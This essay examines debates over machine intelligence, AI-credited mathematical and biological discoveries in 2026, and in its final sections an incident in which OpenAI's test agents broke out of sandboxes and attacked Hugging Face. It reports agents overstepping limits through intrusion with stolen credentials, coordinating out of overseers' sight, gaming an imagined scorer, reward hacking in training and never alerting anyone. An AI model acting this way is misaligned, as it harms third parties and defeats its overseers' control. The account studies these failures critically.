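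The distinction between formal and functional competence comes from research on the brain. The areas that process language respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, and some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. If language and thought can be separate in people, a fluent machine need not be good at thinking. Mahowald and colleagues found that models had largely mastered formal competence but were uneven in functional competence, which often took special training or outside tools. This assessment has held up better than most sceptical writing of the time, since developers have improved models by those means.

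Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of thought at MIT, uses the same distinction in his essay for the journal Daedalus, *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), to explain why models are so uneven. He recalls that o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 per cent of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the hard contest but less than 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. Stronger models have appeared since, so these gaps may have closed.

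Tenenbaum thinks language models lack a foundation that brains have from the start, which is the ability to model a changing world and choose actions likely to achieve a goal. Mice have this ability, even though their brains are about a thousand times smaller than ours and they have no training text. He would build that foundation first and add language to it, whereas the AI industry starts with language and gives the model tools to make it more rational.

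In prototypes from Tenenbaum's group, a language model translates a description into a small program, which calculates the probabilities. One study is about judging an athlete's strength from race results. Suppose half of all canoeists are strong, and strong ones win 80 per cent of their races while weak ones win 40 per cent. If Sam wins, the probability that Sam is strong rises from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. Now suppose Sam had an energy drink, which raises a weak canoeist's chance of winning to 60 per cent and makes no difference to a strong one. The probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent. People adjust their judgments to such information, and the prototype came much closer to their answers than a language model reasoning in words did. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. In the areas where his models predict people best, scientists wrote at least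 part of the program by hand.

Tenenbaum traces his design to the classical theory of rational agents, which estimate the rewards, costs and probabilities of their actions and choose the most valuable one. Russell's coffee robot works the same way. Farrell and Shalizi argued that language models are not optimisers, and if Tenenbaum is right, that is part of what is wrong with them. A system with the foundation he thinks they lack should be less brittle, but it would also be more like the agents that Russell worries about, which is awkward for anyone who finds the limits of language models reassuring.

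### One scale or many

Gopnik rejects the Nature article's question. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." This fits her view that exploiting, exploring and caring are separate kinds of intelligence that interfere with each other. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls intelligence an ill-defined concept with roots in race science. She adds that the term "AI" lumps together separate systems for folding proteins, playing chess and translating, which makes people imagine a single flexible machine. She is right about the term, but the Nature article's claim about breadth concerns language models, and a single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry.

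In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why a single scale of intelligence doesn't work. Suppose a person scores 60 on language, 50 on mathematics and 90 on vision, and a model scores 90, 95 and 20. With equal weights, the model averages 68 and the person 67. If vision counts double, the person averages 73 and the model 56. No natural fact determines the right weights. They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant score on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence. They still use the term for the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, which comes in degrees.

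Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to remove the arbitrariness with a formula. They defined an agent's intelligence as the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V, where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights are still a choice, and nobody can calculate K in general, but the proposal is at least definite.

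Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also cite Legg and Hutter's definition in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a response they published in Nature. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of redefining AGI, and the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise points out a shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Marcus and his colleagues fairly argue that success on well-known tests does not establish flexible ability in the real world. But they also object that models merely approximate intelligence by statistics, and the definition they cite does not support this objection because it counts only what an agent achieves. A system that reached its goals in enough unfamiliar environments would qualify, whatever went on inside it.

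Company leaders have used the term AGI even more loosely. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

### Papers that assume human traits

Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, thinks that much of his field takes for granted that language models have humanlike traits. Over two years he peer-reviewed hundreds of computer science papers, and IBM (2026) reports that 57 per cent of them assumed this from the start. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77 per cent concluded that the models have them. The papers one reviewer receives are not a random sample, and the 77 per cent figure could be high because models really do have some of the traits.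 Comparing papers that made the assumption with papers that didn't would show more clearly whether it biased the results.

In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, de Wynter (2026) built a small neural network inside a medieval strategy game. Goats carry the signals through arrangements that act as logic gates; a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. He proves that the game can in principle run any computation, including a language model's. Someone who says that a language model cooperates or has intentions must therefore say the same of the goats or explain the difference. De Wynter takes no side on whether models have such traits. He asks researchers to start by assuming that language models are not unique in this respect, and to state what measurement would settle the matter.

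This is a good rule for experimenters, but the goat example isn't an argument against machine intelligence. A single neuron passing on a chemical signal doesn't look intelligent either, yet billions of them together produce human thought.

People who are not researchers make the same assumption. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* introduces the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in random patterns, and warns that knowing the speaker is a computer may not prevent it. In a survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more.

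### Behaviour, mechanism and risk

Chen and his co-authors think behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. Maudlin, Bender and Tenenbaum think it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Judging a system's risk requires evidence of what it can do and different evidence of what it will do.

A system's behaviour is enough to establish what it can do. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) calls the Nature comment's reasoning circular, because engineers design models to produce the same signs of thought that the comment uses to judge them. Yet he grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same is true of a machine that behaves as if it can break into a computer network, and the network's owner loses the data in either case.

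Mechanism matters more for predicting what a system will do in untested situations. Two models might both refuse harmful orders in every test, one because training has made it refuse them everywhere and the other because it recognises tests. Examining their internal workings might reveal the difference. Research on how models reason about other people's beliefs shows a similar gap between test results and behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models match people on static tests and represent what someone believes separately from what is true. But the links between those representations and action planning are brittle, so a good test score is a poor guide to how a model will treat people during a long task.

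Neither kind of evidence requires deciding whether a model is intelligent or wants anything. *Position* (2026), a paper on research into misbehaving AI, includes a checklist that puts this into practice. Under it, researchers should define a behaviour such as deception by observable criteria, and avoid the language of intent unless they have strong evidence for it. They should also list two to five other explanations, such as role-play or confusion, and include control cases that look like deception but aren't.

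The controls matter because real deception may be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain it, and a test detects 9 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 flagged transcripts, about 15 per cent, would be real cases. A researcher who never measured the false alarms might report all 59 as deception, and a sceptic who attributed all 59 to anthropomorphism would miss the 9 real cases.

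## Discoveries credited to AI models in 2026

Alison Gopnik said in October 2025 that a system would impress her if it designed experiments and discovered something nobody around it knew. Over the next thirteen months, AI companies credited their models with hundreds of mathematical results and with finding an unknown enzyme system in viruses. These claims are a better test of her account than puzzles are, because the person who sets a puzzle already knows the answer. They are also harder to judge, since the companies choose what to announce and experts may need months to determine how much of a result is new.

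### Sixty-eight open problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open. Some of the problems are famous, but others were obscure until Bloom's site revived them, and models have solved many of the obscure ones by slightly modifying well-known techniques. When a company announces that its model has solved an Erdős problem, it may therefore be one that hardly any mathematician had tried.

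Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the Erdős problems he thought most difficult and significant. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he chose 68 and estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre. A person who solved any of the 68 would get a paper in a leading journal.

Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. This rules out plausible but invalid proofs, though it adds a great deal of work. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in May, its proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

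Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could use Lean and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1, but Epoch did not count it after later calculating that the attempt had cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

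Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose sums all differ | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
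| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at other problems on the list.

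### What the model added to Erdős's first problem

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, since their 16 possible selections give the 16 totals from 0 to 15. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member can be for a set of a given size.

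A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ selections. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the two examples, the fraction is 8/16, or 0.5, and 7/16, or about 0.44. Mathematicians had found large sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

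For problem 74, the model also proved that a certain kind of infinite network can't exist, although Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that it did. Someone who had only absorbed what mathematicians believed would have agreed with Erdős both times. The training data could not have contained the proofs, because nobody knew of any when Bloom made his list.

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI looked briefly at the repeated solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, they judge that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, which one would not expect from a memorised proof. They are careful about how much originality this implies, because solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Bloom is still working out what the proof of problem 1 contains. He found it more natural after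 restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

Others have since made much faster progress on the list. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), recorded on 29 October that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that OpenAI has not named or made public. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results came from a fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. They include claimed answers to some well-known questions, such as one about operator algebras from the 1940s.

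Dividing 722 by 4,000 would not give a success rate, because several manuscripts can concern one result and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures. OpenAI improved on this by giving the number of problems, but it didn't disclose its prompts. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September had asked AI companies to disclose theirs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

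International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel described the papers as including solutions to hundreds of open questions but has not endorsed them. Many of the papers come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI admits that the others may contain errors.

For an earlier batch of problems, in its August paper, OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for at least ten years. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The results may well be correct, but part of what looked like discovery was the transmission of existing ideas.

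### Navier–Stokes and the state of the checks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

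About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. OpenAI had started the project on 1 September after hearing that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a method exists and is worth paying to look for.

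Mathematicians also exchanged rumours about where the proof had come from. Howlett reported in Scientific American that OpenAI denied all the allegations (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, and that the proofs differ significantly. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

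Lean confirms that code proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the right one or that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its Navier–Stokes paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

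Outside checks of the later claims are patchy. On 10 November five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted its model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. They checked that the Lean code addresses the right problem but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. On the same day, he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Specialists had certified the Riemann proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet said that either proof's statement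 in Lean, a proof-checking language, matches the real problem. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent sure the Riemann proof is correct. The fluid proof also relies on a numerical certificate that had not been released.

### The enzyme system

On 23 September Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Oddities in DNA have led to important tools before, including the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which began with an unusual repeated sequence that scientists noticed in bacteria.

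Some 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 leads, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short repeats beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and one for a protein nobody could identify. Earlier studies had described the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

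Anthropic named the system ART, but nobody knows what it does. People did all the laboratory work, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic published.

Four days later, the New York Times reported that Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. According to the article, which The Irish Times carried as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Cumhuriyet's Turkish article *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's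 models for the last three. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his team's findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

If the Copenhagen findings did reach Claude through training, the case illustrates Gopnik's claim, because the model reproduced information from people and nobody noticed the source. If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing in similar data, as often happens in science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

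Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre first discussed the system with Claude, and checking whether the agents still picked out the repeats. It could also publish the agents' logs, so that others could see whether the agents worked through thousands of candidates or went almost straight to the repeats.

Claude may have discovered ART after Mestre did, or it may not have discovered anything, and Mestre's four years of work don't settle this by themselves. Gopnik's distinction is about how a learner arrives at a belief. She rightly counts it as finding out when a child works out which blocks set off a blicket detector, even though the experimenter already knows.

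### Is recombination innovation?

The Yang–Mills proof fits Gopnik's view that models prove theorems by reusing steps people have written down. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

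The second part of the problem is whether the theory rules out massless particles. Witten thinks nobody has left comparable partial work to build on there, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If Gopnik is right that models mainly finish what people have left half done, they should not solve this part for a long time. If a model solves it soon, her explanation would be much weaker.

But most human mathematics is also recombination, and a definition of innovation that excluded it would leave very few innovators. Gopnik's 2023 definition requires only inferences that go beyond what is already known, so recombination can qualify. Disproving a conjecture that had stood for 95 years is a much bigger step than working out that a taller ladder reaches a higher shelf. On any ordinary reading of the definition, the disproof of problem 1 counts as innovation, and the enzyme counts only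 if there was no leak.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, has compared what Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis to finding the book with the proof in a library that holds every possible book and taking it off the shelf. He borrowed the image of the library from the mathematician Daniel Litt. Gopnik's library holds only what people have written. If every book in Litt's library has 1,000 characters from a set of 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ books, and a catalogue number written in the same symbols must also be 1,000 characters long, so finding a book takes as much information as writing it.

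A better reply from Gopnik's defenders is that the model itself did not distinguish truth from falsehood. It produced many candidates, and Lean, which people built, rejected the bad ones. That is consistent with the 2023 argument that nothing in a language model's training on text is aimed at truth. It also explains why the failures cost so much. But GPT-6 Astra could run Lean while it worked, read the errors and change its argument, and a scientist who relies on a telescope still makes discoveries. The 2023 argument may therefore apply to a model by itself but not to an agent that can check its work.

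Defenders can also argue that a proof is not an explanation. Gopnik listed theory building among the truth-seeking processes, and few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, but they wanted to know why it was true. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he admits he doesn't yet understand. Litt makes a similar point about choosing questions, saying that in his own work finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. In problem 1, Erdős chose the question and Bloom put it on the list of Erdős problems.

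### Where nothing checks the answer

Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well. A theorem does not change while someone is working on it, a computer can test a proof at any hour, and a failed attempt costs only money. A biologist has to grow cells, wait, and allow for contamination and chance. In the ART work, for example, the agents found a pattern in data that people had already collected, but investigating what the system does required laboratory experiments, which people ran.

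AI research falls between the two because a computer can run the experiments but can't judge whether they were worth running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the papers.

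The study has only two cases, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, the study comes closer than the mathematics to what Gopnik means by exploring, because the agents had to judge for themselves what would make a good result. It is the best evidence here that models' success depends on having a clear target.

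For AI risk, it may therefore be more useful to ask how quickly an attempt at a task can be checked than whether a model innovates. Breaking into a computer is like proving a theorem, since an agent can see whether a password or piece of attack code works and try again within seconds. Making a new poison is more like the enzyme work, because somebody has to produce the substance and test it.

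## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, a task in which an agent quickly learns whether an attempt has worked. People then argued over whether it makes sense to say that the agents wanted, believed or decided anything. The incident is the best evidence so far on whether an AI system needs goals of its own to be dangerous.

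Most of the facts come from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

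### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent that succeeds can retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each agent's instructions were to use one particular flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. To measure the models' full ability, it left out the safeguards it uses in its products.

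ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to attack with the specified flaw. OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software, and left a request for help there. Others found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

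On 11 July, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used previously unknown software flaws and passwords that users had accidentally made public. They took some internal data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by the time the company began stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two attacks the next day and reports that neither affected customers' data.

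### A scorer that did not exist

The agents could have passed the test without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks. Instead the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how that scorer worked.

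Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 were interested in both. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent and solutions for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these results carefully. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, calling attempts to look them up online a primary driver of the incident.

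Hiding the solutions better would have done little to stop agents that already had their flags. Telling the agents accurately how OpenAI would score the test, or giving them an accepted way to report that a task was impossible, might have stopped many of them. OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken tasks and to stop or ask for clarification.

The August reports rule out the innocent explanation that the agents did not understand what they were doing. Fortune (2026) had raised this possibility in late July, suggesting that they may not have considered their actions cheating and quoting a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. The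 investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model, which had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A human reading its summaries may therefore see a more purposeful agent than the transcripts contain. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though it did not pay for the work. The counts of agents and messages are much more reliable than the account of motives.

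### Marcus's first response

Soon after OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, Marcus wrote about the intrusion in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. His one "small comfort" was that the system had not developed a goal or motive of its own and was just trying to cheat on a test. He suspected OpenAI of enjoying the drama, and noted that the company had removed safeguards that might have prevented the attack. He expected more incidents like it and wanted the industry to slow down, or to pause until its security was in order. He thought companies would do this only if the law made them liable for the harm they cause.

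This was consistent with his long-standing view that AI is unreliable, and shows that someone can deny that AI has goals of its own and still want strong measures against it. Some of what he wrote needs correcting in light of the August reports. He said that the system was "following instructions", but the instructions allowed only one method, and the agents broke the test's rules while pursuing its aim. He also called the episode a training exercise and not a real-life incident, which was true of the test but not of the attack on Hugging Face.

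His reassurance is also weaker than it sounds, because a system with a modest goal may still do serious harm if it doesn't weigh the consequences of its methods. A person who wanted only to pass an exam would rarely break into another company to find out how the exam was marked, because the risk would be out of proportion to the reward. The agents did not weigh risk against reward in this way.

### Steps towards someone else's goal

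An essay in Social Europe gives the fullest argument that OpenAI's agents were not really agents. It defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The essay argues that the agents failed this test because they kept working on impossible tasks, and that real agents would have questioned the tasks or broken out to be free.

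The intermediate goals do not change this conclusion. The agents sought access to Hugging Face to learn about the scorer so that they could pass, and OpenAI had set the goal of passing.

The essay responds to the objection that people also obey absurd orders. It argues that a person who does so has to overcome their own judgment, values or discomfort, which is why we hold them responsible. On this view, an AI system has nothing to overcome, so responsibility stays with the people who set its goals and operating conditions.

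The essay is right about where the first goal came from, but not all of the agents' later goals followed from it. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. One remarked that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, so that the rest could learn from the results. No user had asked for this, and the agents had mostly picked up the aim from one another's messages.

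The author traces such behaviour to training, since OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this training. This explains the behaviour well, but it is a weak reason to deny that the goal was the agents' own. People's kindness also has causes, such as their genes and upbringing, and we still call it theirs. The essay defines agency by originating goals, so it needs to specify what kind of cause disqualifies a goal, and it does not.

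The author calls the refusals statistical variation, because the same model refused in some runs and joined in others. But people in the same situation also act differently, and one person may act differently from day to day. A more informative test would be whether refusals become more common as the proposed action gets worse. The pattern in the records seems uneven. One agent with access to a stolen email account asked whether it could write to a researcher for permission to use a dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering, though both were probably taking part in the hacking. Another agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Training seems to have left the agents with some limits in odd places, but this does not establish that they held values.

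Whatever the right definition, the argument about sub-goals does not make the systems safer. A stolen password opens the same files whether the thief is serving his own purposes or carrying out a task. The author accepts this, calling such a system "an extremely dangerous instrument" and comparing it to Bostrom's imagined machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips. People who warn about losing control of AI could accept nearly all of this, since their argument requires only that a system pursue some goal over many steps. The essay overstates the attack a little, since about 1,200 agents used the message board but only about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

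### Wanted, felt and died

The argument over language began on the last weekend of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely shared essay about the incident, describing three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that models calculate with numbers but communicate in English, which made the message board look eerily like people talking to each other. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that critics found Patel's account fanciful.

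Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, was the critic who drew the most attention. Marcus (2026) reprinted and endorsed his objections in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objected to Patel's statements that agents felt time passing, became giddy with excitement, desperately wanted things, and died. He said that the agents experience nothing and were never alive. He thinks such language distracts from lax containment, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

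He is right about feeling and dying. Nothing in either report shows that the agents felt anything. An agent that wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board was producing the kind of text people write when they discover something. The self-sacrifice that impressed some readers also looks less noble in the transcripts, where one agent judged that its own chance of passing was already close to zero and concluded that ending its run to help the others was "rational".

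But Seth went further and said that agents do not assume things, want things or figure things out, but do what their code tells them, "just as water finds its way down a slope". This leaves out a large part of the explanation for the attack. The agents kept going after they had the flags because they wrongly assumed that a scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues use "believed" throughout for this reason, and the word need not imply consciousness, any more than it does when a programmer says that a satnav "thinks" the car is in a field.

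The comparison with water also fails because water only flows downhill, and cannot flow over a ridge to reach a lower valley beyond it. The agents did work that brought them no immediate benefit, such as building shared tools and searching for passwords, because it might help later. No one had written code directing them to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came from the model's training and its situation, so OpenAI had to search through transcripts to find out why it happened.

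By contrast, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating AI systems as humanlike is a much better way to predict their behaviour, since they have learned from human text and developers then train them to have a personality. His method predicts the excuse that everyone else was doing it, which people also make, and the message board's rules about who owned a job and who could veto it.

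But comparing the agents to the staff of a large company is wrong in one important way. Suppose that one person in a hundred would alert somebody on discovering that colleagues were breaking into another company. If 1,200 people decided independently, the chance that none of them would do so is about six in a million, yet none of the agents did. Some noted that they had no user to tell, which explains part of this. The rest is easier to understand given that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They were more like one person copied hundreds of times than a crowd, and a gap in that person's judgment would appear in nearly every copy. It is therefore a mistake to count on a conscientious minority among AI agents, as one might in a large company.

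### The people responsible

The strongest case for avoiding talk of civilisations concerns OpenAI's own conduct. Olson (2026) argues in the newspaper column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that Patel's language distracts from the company's human failures. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the company benefits from talk of autonomy and intent because it can avoid responsibility and make its products seem powerful.

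Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service as a message board, but the person on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, staff found that somebody or something had taken it over. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

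OpenAI also found that its training had strengthened this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward, an example of the gap between reward and intention that worries Russell. Such forbidden probing became more common over the training run.

Wijk and colleagues could not assess any of this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. Their report therefore contains vivid accounts of the agents' behaviour and much less about the people who ran the tests. A reader who knows only the message board will get a one-sided picture, as Seth feared.

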